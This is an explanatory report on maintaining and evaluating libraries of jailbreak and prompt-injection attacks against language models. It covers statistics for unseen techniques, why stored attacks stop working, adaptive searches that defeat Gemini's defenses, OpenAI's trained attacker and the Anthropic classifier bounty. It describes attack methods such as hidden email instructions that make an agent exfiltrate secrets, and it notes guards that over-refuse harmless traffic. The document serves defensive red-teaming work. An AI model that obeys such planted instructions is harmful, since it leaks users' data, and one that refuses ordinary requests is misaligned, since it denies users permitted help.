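Suppose a library records 400 finds that use 60 techniques. Of these techniques, 24 have appeared once and 12 have appeared twice, while the other 24 account for the remaining 352 finds. Then

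f1 / n = 24 / 400 = 6%

About one find in 17 (6%) should reveal a new technique. Because the counts are small, the estimate is uncertain, with a range of roughly 3% to 9% by a common approximation.

A related formula, Chao1, estimates a minimum for the number of techniques still unseen. It also uses f2, the number of techniques seen exactly twice:

f1² / (2 × f2) = 24² / (2 × 12) = 24

There are then at least 84 techniques, and the library holds at most 71% of them, even though 94% of new finds should use a technique it already has. The estimate of 24 missing techniques is about right if the rare techniques are all similarly rare, and too low if some are much rarer than others.

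The two results also give a rough forecast. If the 24 unseen techniques share the 6% equally, each has a 0.25% chance of appearing in any one find. The next 100 finds should reveal about five of them, and the next 400 about 15. The first 400 finds produced 60 techniques, so each new technique will take about four times as many finds as before. A team could use this forecast to decide when to move its testers to another part of the system.

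Tests on software give the estimate some support. Böhme ran a popular fuzzer on six programs for a combined 8.2 months and found the estimates had reasonably low bias, even though the fuzzer chose inputs based on what had worked before. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered* (2026) tested f1/n on simulated bugs and found its average never fell below the true value. In one simulation with 20 bugs and 100 encounters, the sample contained every bug about 89% of the time, but the estimate still averaged 0.6%.

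For attacks on language models, the duplicate rule is the most serious problem, because three reviewers could sort the same 400 finds in three different ways. The table's figures are invented, but each row uses the same formulas.

| How strictly the reviewer merges | Techniques | Seen once | Seen twice | Chance the next is new | Unseen techniques, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merges anything similar | 45 | 12 | 10 | 3% | 7 |
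| Merges clear repeats | 60 | 24 | 12 | 6% | 24 |
| Merges only near-copies | 130 | 80 | 20 | 20% | 160 |

Real reviewers differ this much in how they classify attacks. In the study by Iyer and colleagues, two experts chose the same type for only 70% of sampled attacks, although they agreed on the broader grid cell for 86%. To compare its estimates from one quarter to the next, a team therefore has to write down its duplicate rule and keep to it. It also needs a rule for attacks that combine techniques. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) notes that one test input can belong to several species, and Böhme provides a separate model for that case.

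The count has to use the original finds, before any system like Simula expands them into synthetic variants. If a team generated ten variants of every attack and counted them as finds, no technique would appear only once, and the estimated chance of finding a new technique would be zero even though nobody had searched for one.

Attackers also change what there is to find. The programs in Böhme's experiments stayed the same during testing, but a deployed model gains tools and has its weaknesses repaired, and attackers drop techniques that have stopped working. Attacks found last year may describe a system that no longer exists, but using only recent ones leaves fewer to count. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) raises a similar concern about clean test results, whose statistics assume that attempts are roughly independent. Kaur considers the effect of adaptive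 attacks on rare harms the most important open question for those results.

Even in ordinary software, it is unclear whether finding flaws leaves fewer to find. *SoK* (the survey of vulnerability research, not the jailbreak study with the same abbreviation) cites one study that found no clear depletion in mature software and another that found a decline in flaws in the OpenBSD operating system after years of audits.

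The estimate also covers only the kind of search that produced the finds. A team that never tests audio might calculate a 1% chance of a new technique and still be exposed to dozens of audio attacks. Calculating the estimate separately for each source of finds would help, since staff may have stopped finding new techniques while paid outsiders still find them. The estimate doesn't account for severity, and the one new technique in the next 17 finds could matter more than all the others.

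Researchers have begun to use these methods on language models, though apparently not yet on attacks. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses f1/n and Chao1 to estimate how many distinct items a model has yet to produce when sampled repeatedly. It also has the duplicate problem, because paraphrases that its method fails to merge inflate f1. *SENECA* (2026) uses related estimates to detect wrong answers. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) is closer to attack libraries because it studies how fast a catalogue of model failures grows as people observe more failures. It points out that existing catalogues report only a final count, and that the missing test is to count the kinds of failure found in samples of different sizes.

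A developer with a catalogue like Google's could run that test on its own records if it had logged every confirmed find, including duplicates. Without the duplicates, which many teams would be tempted to delete, it couldn't tell which techniques had appeared only once.

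## How stored attacks lose their value

An attack usually enters the library because it worked against one system on one day. If it fails months later, the developer may have fixed the underlying weakness, or the model may only have learned to refuse that particular text. The attack may also have depended on a detail that has since changed, or it may have succeeded by luck. The replay score falls in every case, so a lower score can mean that the system has improved or only that the stored attacks no longer test it well.

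A library can also grow while finding fewer failures. In the Italian study of Claude models, fixed text rewrites succeeded in 0.17% of attempts on one of the two older models and 0.04% on the other. At the lower rate, 10,000 more prompts of that kind would produce about four confirmed failures.

### Attacks the system has learned

Publishing an attack can make it less effective. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), Greedy Coordinate Gradient succeeded on 44% to 50% of harmful requests against GPT-3.5, depending on the source of the requests. After researchers released the attack texts, its success rate on GPT models fell to about 5% in a test on 5 June 2024, "likely due to safety patches". The drop doesn't show whether OpenAI fixed the weakness or only blocked the published texts.

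The same doubt applies to any developer that trains its model on its own attack library. The replay score may fall almost to zero while new wordings of the same techniques still work.

Attacks can also reach the training data by accident, since many attack collections are public on the web. If a developer trains on conversations from its live product, stored attacks replayed against that product can end up there too. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) warns that developers can train against public prompts and tune their systems to satisfy public judges, which raises scores without making the systems more robust.

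Maple and colleagues describe another possibility, in which a model learns to recognize the style of a jailbreak and refuses anything written that way, including harmless requests. The stored attacks then fail, but over-refusal increases. A tester can check for this by writing a harmless request in the same style and seeing whether the model answers.

### A date that nobody set

For many open models, the software that formats a conversation automatically adds today's date to the system prompt, so an unchanged test sends a slightly different input every day. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) measured how much this affects stored jailbreaks.

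One test used 786 prompts from six families of attack, all of which had worked on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, with the date set to 26 April 2026. The researchers kept the software the same and made the model always choose its most probable next word, which removes the usual randomness. When they reran the prompts with the same date, all 786 produced exactly the same responses.

Changing only the date caused 15% to 32% of the stored attacks that had previously worked to fail. With the date set to 14 July 2026, 79.8% still worked. On eight other dates, picked at random from 2024 to 2026, between 67.9% and 84.9% worked.

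Although 54.3% of these attacks failed on at least one of the eight dates, only 2.5%, or about 20 prompts, failed on all eight. A tester who replayed the library once, on the worst date, and kept only the attacks that worked would have deleted about 250, at least 230 of which worked on another date. Success rates also varied more for some types of attack than for others. Across the nine dates, the largest family's rate never fell below 81%, but another's ranged from 43% to 92%.

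The attacks mostly failed because of how they had been chosen. On ordinary test questions, moving between two plausible dates switched a median of 6.6% of answers between right and wrong, but the total score moved by only about two percentage points because the switches largely cancelled out. A library made up only of successful attacks has no gains to offset its losses when the date changes, because it leaves out attacks that failed on 26 April but would have worked in July. Zahran and colleagues suggest that some stored attacks had only narrowly succeeded, so a small change was enough to make the model refuse. Results were much steadier for harmless prompts that the researchers had not selected by outcome, and no plausible date significantly changed how often any model refused them.

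Other details can matter as much as the date. In a pilot with 32 stored successful attacks, processing four prompts at a time instead of one reversed nine results, and upgrading one piece of software reversed two.

The results come from small open models with randomness switched off, so they can't be used to estimate the rate for commercial products. On the larger Llama-3.1-8B, 84% to 90% of 472 attacks still worked after the date changed. But testers are unlikely to notice on their own that a date change can make an attack fail, because none of the eleven widely used evaluation tools the researchers checked keeps the date constant by default.

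A library entry should record the attack's complete input, including the hidden parts, along with the model version, randomness settings, software versions, batch size, guard, tools and judge. If the attack later fails, the tester can rerun it under the recorded conditions and, if it still works there, change one condition at a time to find the cause. This requires the old model version, which a developer can keep but which is often unavailable to a company that uses another company's model through an API.

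Fixing the date makes two replays comparable, but it doesn't show what customers will see on other days. A team could fix the date when checking for regressions and try several dates before deciding that an attack no longer works.

### Successes that were partly luck

A model's answers vary from run to run, so a stored attack may have succeeded only by chance. *The Great Pretender* (2026) points out that standard evaluations try each prompt once, so they can count a prompt that works in 1 of 10 attempts the same as one that works in all 10.

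Suppose an automated search tries 1,000 prompts once each. A hundred of them work half the time, and the other 900 work 2% of the time. The search will store about 68 successes, 50 from the first group and 18 from the second. If the team replays those 68 against the unchanged system the next day, about 25 will work, so the library's success rate will have dropped from 100% to about 37%.

*The Great Pretender* proposes admitting a prompt only if it succeeds in every one of a set number of attempts. With three attempts, this rule would exclude almost all the weak prompts in the example, but also seven in eight of the prompts that work half the time. That may be acceptable in a dataset for comparing attack methods, but for a developer, a jailbreak that works half the time is a serious failure and belongs in the library. Its recorded success rate should come from further runs and exclude the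 original success, because the attack would not be in the library without that success.

Luck also affects which requests a search breaks. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes running the same search three times against the same undefended model, changing only the random starting point. The lists of broken requests correlated at 0.62 on average. When the judge graded identical responses twice, its verdicts correlated at 0.93, so most of the variation came from the search. A library built from one run will therefore include some requests that a second run would not have broken and miss others that it would have.

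Repeating an attack gives the judge more chances to be wrong. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers sent unchanged harmful requests to a model many times. Every request appeared to succeed eventually when the check only looked for refusal phrases. The success rate fell to 50% when a language model graded the answers, and to 42% in an informal manual review. Repetition did appear to find harmful answers that testers would have missed by stopping at the first refusal, but the refusal-phrase check counted more than twice as many successes as the manual review.

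A team also needs a rule for deciding when an attack has stopped working. Thirty independent failures in a row are fairly good evidence that an attack's success rate is below 10%, but an attack with a 1% success rate would also fail 30 times in a row 74% of the time. If randomness is switched off and every condition is fixed, the 30 attempts only repeat the same test, so the tester should use the product's normal settings and spread the attempts over several dates.

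### A test set that can be replaced

When a test set loses its value, a developer can build a new one, but writing and checking attacks by hand is slow. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues automated the process in *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025). They took 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, ran four existing attack methods on every request against four small open models, which they called development models, and collected the resulting prompts in one large pool.

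Next, they tried each prompt on all four development models and counted how many it broke. They used those counts to choose a set of 500 prompts, then tested every system on that set. The expensive attacks run only while the set is being built, which makes later tests cheaper. Using the same set also makes the comparison fairer than searching for attacks on each system separately, because a search could get luckier against one system than another.

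The researchers compared several ways of choosing the 500. The simplest was to take the prompts that had broken the most development models. Another was to go through the requests in turn, each time picking the prompt that broke the most development models not yet broken on that request. A third was to take the best prompt for each request and fill the remaining places with the strongest prompts overall. The table shows how these sets and two existing benchmarks performed on ten models that were not used to build them. The third column gives the share of model pairs whose success rates had 95% confidence intervals that did not overlap.

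| Test set | Average attack success rate | Pairs of models told apart | Requests covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, plain requests | 18.4% | 75.6% | 100% |
| WildJailbreaks | 63.2% | 86.7% | 100% |
| Random choice from the pool | 53.1% | 86.7% | 95% |
| Strongest prompts | 81.8% | 71.1% | 77.5% |
| Best prompts for each request | 73.3% | 84.4% | 100% |
| Combination | 80.3% | 75.6% | 100% |

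The strongest 500 prompts succeeded far more often than a random 500 from the same pool. But they were less useful for comparing models, because a prompt that breaks nearly every model gives little information about which is safer. They also left out almost a quarter of the original requests. A developer tracking one product over time may find the set that covers every request more useful, even though its prompts are weaker.

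To renew the set, a developer can add a new attack method or development model, or rerun the process with different random choices. Zhang and colleagues built a second set that shared no prompts with the first, and it put 41 of the 45 possible pairs of models in the same order. That is good evidence that a new set can preserve a ranking, but it doesn't make the raw scores interchangeable. A developer that switches sets should run both on the same system at least once, so that it doesn't mistake a harder test for a weaker system.

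The strongest prompts averaged 81.8% success overall, but only 7% on a Llama 3 model with circuit breakers, a defense that disrupts the model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful content. They averaged about 90% on the other nine models. The prompts had already worked on ordinary small models, so the 7% doesn't show how well an attack designed for the defended model would do. The other models in the comparison, such as GPT-4o and o1, are also now old.

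The method favors weaknesses that several models share. A prompt that breaks only one development model ranks low, even though a developer would want to find such a prompt for its own product. The set also covered only English requests and didn't measure over-refusal. Zhang and colleagues stress that the set is "not a replacement for red-teaming".

### How MLCommons handles a secret test

MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, has taken a more guarded approach. Version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark, from October 2025, tested each system with plain harmful requests and again with the same requests rewritten as jailbreaks. Version 0.7 was a scheme for classifying attacks, not a benchmark release. Version 1.0 was the first complete run of the method, and it tested eight open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) with 264 requests in eleven categories of harm.

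Maple and colleagues name the tested models and publish each one's overall result. They withhold the identity and text of the specific attacks, as well as the judge's models and instructions, partly to prevent misuse and partly to stop developers from tuning systems to the test. Authorized auditors can examine the evidence under controlled conditions. MLCommons also left closed models out of this version, in part because it could not control what their providers did with the prompts. Anyone who tests a hosted product has to reveal the attacks to the company that runs it.

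The secrecy is incomplete, because the 264 original requests came from a public practice set of about 12,000 prompts. A developer could have trained on those requests without seeing the jailbreak versions. Starting with version 1.1, MLCommons plans to draw requests from a private set, add more attacks and use a better judge.

In version 1.0, an average of 11.08% of responses to plain requests were unsafe, compared with 18.65% under attack. MLCommons calls this difference of 7.57 percentage points the Resilience Gap. Version 0.5 had reported a gap of 19.8 points, but Maple and colleagues warn against reading the smaller gap as progress because the two versions used different models, requests, attacks and judges. The three smaller models in version 1.0 had an average gap of about 21 points, close to the version 0.5 figure.

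Three larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. GPT-OSS 120B's rate of unsafe answers was only 3.3 points higher under attack. Maple and colleagues offer several explanations, but the results don't show which is right. The models may be robust, or they may recognize the style of a jailbreak and refuse it. They may also fail to understand some rewritten requests, or the judge may fail to understand some answers.

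A model with a negative gap can still have a serious weakness, because the benchmark averages over eleven attacks. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 12% of plain requests. If ten attacks confuse it and each succeeds 5% of the time, while the eleventh succeeds 60% of the time, the average under attack is 10%. The gap is then minus 2 points, even though an attacker who knew about the eleventh attack would succeed more often than not.

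The judge's errors make small gaps even harder to interpret. When MLCommons checked the judge against human verdicts, it missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Those rates can't hold across the whole benchmark, because a judge with those error rates would flag at least 37.9% of all responses, and this one flagged only 18.65% under attack. The responses used for the check were probably harder to judge than the rest. The judge's error rate on the benchmark is unknown, and could be large enough to explain a gap of two or three points in either direction.

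### What to keep and what to hide

A developer can divide its attack library into a permanent core, a rotating sample, a held-out part and an archive, so that it doesn't have to replay every stored attack.

The permanent core holds every attack that exposed a failure the developer has since repaired. Each replay runs the whole core, with several attempts per attack, to catch regressions. An attack that has failed for a year still belongs in the core, because its continued failure shows that the repair holds. But a low success rate for core attacks is weak evidence of general safety, because these are the attacks the developer has worked hardest to stop.

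Most other usable attacks go into the rotating sample. If there are 800 of them and the team runs a different 200 each week, each attack runs once every four weeks. Rotation limits costs as the library grows and keeps the team from judging the system by the same few prompts every time. The team should spread each week's selection across techniques, or a technique with hundreds of near-identical prompts will dominate the score.

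Developers never train on the held-out part, and the people who repair the system don't see it, which guards against a system that has merely learned the test. If the core score falls while the held-out score doesn't change, the developer has probably blocked particular attacks without improving the system more broadly. As with Google's synthetic variants, the team should hold out whole techniques as well as individual prompts.

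The held-out attacks gradually get used up. If one exposes a dangerous failure, the developer can't leave it unfixed to protect the test. After the fix, the attack has to move to the core, and the team has to find a replacement. Developers can also learn from repeated scores which changes help, even without seeing the prompts, so the team should run the held-out attacks less often than the core.

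The archive is for attacks that have failed many times under varied conditions, because some may work again. The team can leave archived attacks out of routine replays and run them after a major change, such as a new pretraining run or a rewritten system prompt.

The library needs strong security because it is a tested collection of ways to misuse the developer's own product. A leak is most dangerous when it exposes attacks on failures that haven't been fixed, and a leak of the held-out attacks would make them useless as a test. Access should depend on a person's job, and the team should keep replay traffic out of training data. The model's answers need protection as well as the prompts. Zahran and colleagues, for example, kept the harmful responses from their experiment in restricted storage.

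Keeping prompts secret makes it harder for outsiders to check a developer's claims, so some public benchmarks release all of theirs. MLCommons compromises by publishing its method and overall results and letting approved reviewers inspect the rest. The same approach could work for a company's private library, provided the company doesn't choose only friendly reviewers.

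## Searching for attacks the library does not hold

A replay score is the average success rate of old attacks, but an attacker needs only one that works. If a new filter stops 98 of 100 stored attacks, the replay score is 2%, but anyone who tries all 100 will learn which two still work and can keep using them. If the filter stops all 100, the attacker can reword one repeatedly, using the system's responses as a guide. A replay can't show how long it would take to find a version that works, because it only resends the stored attacks unchanged.

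Write s(a) for the chance that attack a succeeds against the current system. Replaying n stored attacks estimates

(s(a₁) + s(a₂) + … + s(aₙ)) / n

An adaptive attacker looks for the largest s(a) among all the texts a person or program could write, most of which are not in the library. Training the model on the library will lower the average but may leave the maximum unchanged. Only a search gives information about the maximum, and it can only show that the maximum is at least as high as the s(a) of the best attack found. If a search finds nothing, a better search might still find a successful attack.

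### Fixed and adaptive attacks on Gemini

Google DeepMind measured the difference on its own Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 Flash models in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). In a typical test, the user asks Gemini to summarize the latest email, which comes from an attacker and contains hidden instructions. The earlier conversation contains an invented secret, such as a passport number. The attack succeeds only if Gemini calls the tool that sends the secret to the attacker. Writing out the command as text doesn't count, so the judge has few borderline cases to decide.

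For each scenario, the researchers prepared 2,000 conversations with different secrets and divided them into training, validation and test sets. They used the training conversations to search for an effective instruction, then scored it on test conversations that were not used in the search. A real attacker must likewise write the email without knowing what the victim and Gemini have discussed.

Three automated searches generated the attacks. Two of them, a tree search and a method that pairs a writing model with a critic, produced readable instructions and refined them. The third added random fragments of text and kept the ones that helped. Against Gemini 2.0 with no defenses, at least one search in every scenario found an instruction that worked in more than 70% of test conversations, and a highly successful instruction cost less than $10 to make.

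The researchers then tested eight defenses, one at a time, in a single scenario where the attacker used a calendar entry to extract a passport number. For the fixed test, they reused unchanged the instructions that the searches had found against undefended Gemini. For the adaptive test, they ran the searches again with the defense switched on. The table shows the highest success rate any of the three searches reached.

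| Defense | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of prompt injection added to the prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Markers placed throughout the retrieved text | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Another model paraphrases the retrieved text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| A warning placed after the retrieved text | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| A filter for improbable text | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Gemini checks its own response | 44.2% | 66.2% |
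| A classifier reads the retrieved text and the response | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| A classifier reads only the user's request and the response | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Shi and colleagues found that the adaptive attack did better than the fixed one in 15 of the 24 combinations of defense and search, and tied in one. The results for the markers show how misleading a fixed test can be. In the fixed test, the markers cut the success rate of the writer-and-critic attacks from 96.8% to 18.0%, and that of the random fragments from 98.6% to 13.0%. A developer could easily have shipped the markers based on those figures, but once the searches could adapt, the rates rose to 82.4% and 64.8%.

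In the other eight combinations, the adaptive attack did worse even though the attacker had more information. The researchers suspect that some defenses give a search poor feedback, so it gets stuck before finding good attacks. Attackers can use old attacks as well as new ones, so the relevant figure for each defense is the higher of the two success rates. For the classifier that reads the retrieved text, that figure is 68.2%, compared with 14.8% for the adaptive search alone. This is a good reason to keep replaying stored attacks alongside any search.

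Two defenses held up fairly well. The classifier in the last row doesn't receive the retrieved text, so an attacker can't write instructions to it directly. The warning tells Gemini not to reveal private information, but it would also obstruct a user who wants to send a passport number to somebody they trust. The researchers tested both defenses against a simple attack that needed only one extra tool call, and they think the defenses may do worse against longer attacks.

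Google trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks from these searches. A fixed set of 1,799 prompts that had worked 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 then worked 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The researchers next let the searches adapt to the new model.

| Search | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
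| Writer and critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Random fragments | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average of the six rates fell from 89% to 42%, but tree search still succeeded 94.6% of the time through the calendar, a tool that Google had left out of the training data. The 18% comes from a different test, the fixed set, which covered five tools, so the gap between 18% and 94.6% is only a rough guide to how much the fixed set missed. Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 cut the 94.6% to 6.2%.

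These tests left out the guards that surround Gemini in Google's products. They also used the same three searches for training and evaluation, so they provide little evidence about methods Google hadn't thought of. In other 2025 work, Nasr and others likewise found that adaptive attacks could defeat many defenses that had looked strong in earlier tests.

Google has since moved on to newer models, and fixed attacks have become even less effective. Most of the successful attacks in AI4I's *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), the first version of the Italian comparison of Claude models, were adaptive. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, compares what it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak each of four models. The researchers found no jailbreak that worked across a wide range of requests for less than an estimated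 $14,000 on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost far less to jailbreak. These results cover help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, so they don't show whether newer Gemini models resist hidden instructions in an email.

### OpenAI trains an attacker

Google's searches revised the text of each attack. OpenAI has also trained the attacker itself, a language model, as it describes in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which the attacker made many attempts and received a reward when one succeeded, so it gradually did more of what worked.

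Before settling on an attack, the attacker can send a draft to a simulator, which simulates the Atlas agent's response and returns the agent's actions and step-by-step reasoning. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again, sometimes several times. This record is much more informative than a pass or fail result. If the agent follows an instruction for 30 steps and then starts treating it as suspicious, the record shows where that happened.

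OpenAI hopes that seeing the agent's reasoning, which outsiders can't see, gives its own attacker a head start. But an outsider might take a very long time to find an attack that depends on reading that reasoning, so this kind of search is better at finding failures than at estimating how soon somebody else will find them.

According to OpenAI, the attacker can lead an agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or even hundreds of steps. In its published example, an email planted in the user's inbox causes the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive when the user asked only for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI also saw attack strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports.

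That last claim is the most interesting and the hardest to assess. OpenAI didn't publish the attacker's success rates or costs, the number of new strategies it found, or the size of the human campaign. If the human campaign was short, it would have left many strategies for the attacker to find. The claim also depends on how OpenAI decides that two attacks are different, which is the duplicate problem again.

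Later documents give more detail about the effort spent searching than about the attacks found. In its system card for GPT-5.6, a report on the model's safety testing, OpenAI says it spent over 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on most harmful requests of a given kind. That is equivalent to running about 80 Nvidia A100 chips for a year. In the card for the preview release, OpenAI says automated red-teaming will run continuously during deployment.

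The security vendor Penligent reports that, according to the GPT-5.6 card, British government testers found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated those attacks, but the testers expected further work to uncover similar ones. If Penligent's account is right, a very large automated search and a team of experts still didn't find every attack. This doesn't show that the experts did better than the search, since some of their rounds may have taken place before the search finished.

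### Thousands of hours against Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published the design and results of a large search in which people looked for attacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two guards that Anthropic trained on synthetic examples, which a model generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. One guard screens what the user sends, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway through.

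In a test reported in January 2025, Anthropic invited 405 people, chosen from 800 applicants, to break a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added safeguards. It gave them ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. A judge model compared each answer with what the same kind of model would produce without safeguards, and counted it as a success if it had at least half as much detail. For most of the program, participants learned which of their answers had passed and could try once more, which let them adapt their attacks.

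Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 people actively took part and spent a total of 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They based the estimate on usage logs and the hours participants reported, which people may exaggerate. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six at the half-detail standard. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

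Anthropic investigated one report that seemed to be a complete success and found that a mistake in the surrounding software was letting through up to 128 tokens of an answer after the guard had flagged it. Participants also found the judge easier to beat than the guards. Long, rambling answers earned points for detail without being much use, so some of the highest scores probably overstate the harm.

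The guards achieved this result partly by refusing about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's Claude app, which is too much for any commercial product. The payment rules may also have kept participants from finding stronger attacks, because they earned their money once they had obtained half the detail and had little reason to go further.

Anthropic also built a more usable version, which increased refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. It refused over 95% of a fixed set of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without the guards. Because the set was fixed, this test was a form of replay. The thousands of hours of adaptive human attack in the January 2025 study were against the unusable version.

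Both human and automated attacks have since beaten the classifiers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that over 3,700 hours of human red-teaming produced one fully successful attack. This was apparently a later test, because the January 2025 study had no fully successful attack. The institute then developed what it believes is the first automated attack to succeed against the classifiers. The attack relied only on whether the system had blocked each input. The same method defeated the input guard on OpenAI's GPT-5 without any human-written attacks to start from.

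### How long experts take to break a model

A test can also measure how long it takes to find an attack. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, UK AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart by how long its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes for the earlier system, using a weakness that was already public. For the later system, they needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new attack.

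Each figure comes from a single attempt at a task where luck matters a great deal. If the two systems were equally hard to break, and breaks came at random at a constant hourly rate, the later time would still be at least 42 times the earlier one in about 1 of 43 comparisons. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but it can't be ruled out. The need for a new attack is better evidence that the defenses had improved. The case for improvement is also stronger because the experts had presumably become more skilled in between, which should have shortened the second attempt.

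The improvement was far from general. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and some recent systems still fell to basic, widely available attacks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, put the time needed for a jailbreak at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public competition, a model's score on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. The institute attributes the differences mostly to how much work each company has put into its defenses.

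More recently, the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report from May. The drop from seven hours to six doesn't show that safeguards had weakened slightly, because the harmful requests were of a different kind and companies have usually put their strongest safeguards on biology.

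The time to a break is useful to a developer because it measures the attacker's effort, which an attack success rate does not. A casual attacker might manage a break that takes ten minutes, but most people won't manage one that takes an expert seven hours. Once somebody publishes the attack, though, the next person may need only minutes.

### What people and programs each find

Human and automated search overlap. Some participants in the Anthropic program used other language models to help write their attacks. The British team has software that sends a model thousands of prompts after a refusal, as The Star describes. People devised the team's automated attack on the classifiers. A developer still has to divide its spending between salaries and bounties on one side and computing on the other, and each gets it something different.

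People have been better than programs at noticing things nobody asked them to look for. In the Anthropic test, for example, a search that tried only to persuade the model might never have noticed the software mistake. Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that a program tends to keep exploiting whatever earns its reward. OpenAI's report of new strategies is evidence that trained attackers can now do better than that, though without a count it is hard to say how much better.

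A program can try many more harmful requests than people can. The Italian study tried 7,826, while Anthropic's participants worked on ten. The choice of those ten affected the results, since the easiest drew more than 30 successful reports and the hardest only four. People, however, cover more methods. Anthropic's participants used gradual conversations, role-play, codes, text inside images, and harmful tasks broken into innocent-looking parts, whereas Google's evaluation used three searches that its researchers had designed in advance. A team that wants both kinds of coverage can have people find a method and a program try it on every request.

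Much of the human contribution comes from a small number of people. In *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025) analyzed a ten-day contest with 11 challenges and 217 active players. The players knew that every challenge had a solution, which a red-teamer testing a real product does not know. About 98% of players solved the easiest challenge, but only 34% solved the last. Of the 74 who solved the last one, 73 had solved at least ten challenges. The number of people or hours in a human search is therefore a poor guide to its strength, and a developer who doubled the hours by recruiting beginners could learn little more.

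Automated search is much easier to repeat. Shi and colleagues found their first successful injections by hand, but stopped relying on manual search alone because the models changed too fast and their answers varied too much from run to run. A program can attack each new version overnight with the same settings and number of attempts. Its results will still vary by chance, but the team can run it several times and measure the variation. People can't repeat a search this way because they remember what worked last time, and even a weekly competition draws people with different skills each time.

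This kind of search is repeatable, but its results depend on the attacking model. Franco (2026), who wrote up the Italian study, points out that the attacking model found its successful attacks without a human expert. A different model might have found more attacks, or different ones, which is why the change of attacker before the Fable 5.1 round made that round hard to interpret. OpenAI sees this dependence as a benefit, because an attacker built on its best models should improve as they do.

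A developer can use both a fixed attacking model and its newest model, for different purposes. It can run the fixed attacker against every version with the same budget and use the results to compare versions. It can use its newest model to find attacks and leave those results out of the comparison. The fixed attacker will gradually become too weak to find anything. Before then, the developer should run the old and new attackers side by side on the same version for a while.

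## From a found attack to a repaired system

Finding an attack doesn't make anyone safer until the developer repairs the weakness behind it. How long that takes depends on which part of the system has to change and how many other findings are waiting. A rushed repair may stop only the reported wording of the attack, or it may start blocking harmless requests.

### One week of attack and repair

The guard maker Astroware describes a fixed weekly schedule in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), its July report on a guard that screens users' prompts. Each week has four days of attacks and three days of repairs.

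On days one to four, outsiders attack an agent that has tools and access to planted secrets, such as passwords and access keys. The guard reads each prompt before the agent does, and it is left unchanged for all four days so that every attacker faces the same defense. Some attackers try to make the agent write something harmful, while others try to make it reveal a secret.

Several judges score each response as a full success, partial success or refusal, and Astroware averages their scores. Scoring for the secrets requires the exact planted text, because a convincing fake could fool a model acting as judge. A filter removes submissions too similar to others. Attackers earn more for new and effective attacks. They may encode their prompts, but the underlying language must be English.

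On days five to seven, Astroware selects the successful attacks and retrains the guard on them. The next cycle starts on day eight against the new guard.

At best, the repair comes about seven days after an attack submitted in the first hour of the cycle, and three days after one submitted just before the deadline. An attack invented just after the deadline has to wait for the next cycle, so its repair takes about ten days. HaloGuard's weights are public, and people who run their own copies stay exposed until they install a new version.

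In November, *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) added a second guard, which screens the agent's answer as it appears. An attacker now has to get past both guards, so Astroware needed a rule for which one to retrain. If the prompt broke the written policy and the input guard let it through, the attack becomes training data for the input guard. If the prompt was acceptable, or harmful in a way the input guard couldn't have recognized, and the answer turned harmful, the attack becomes training data for the output guard.

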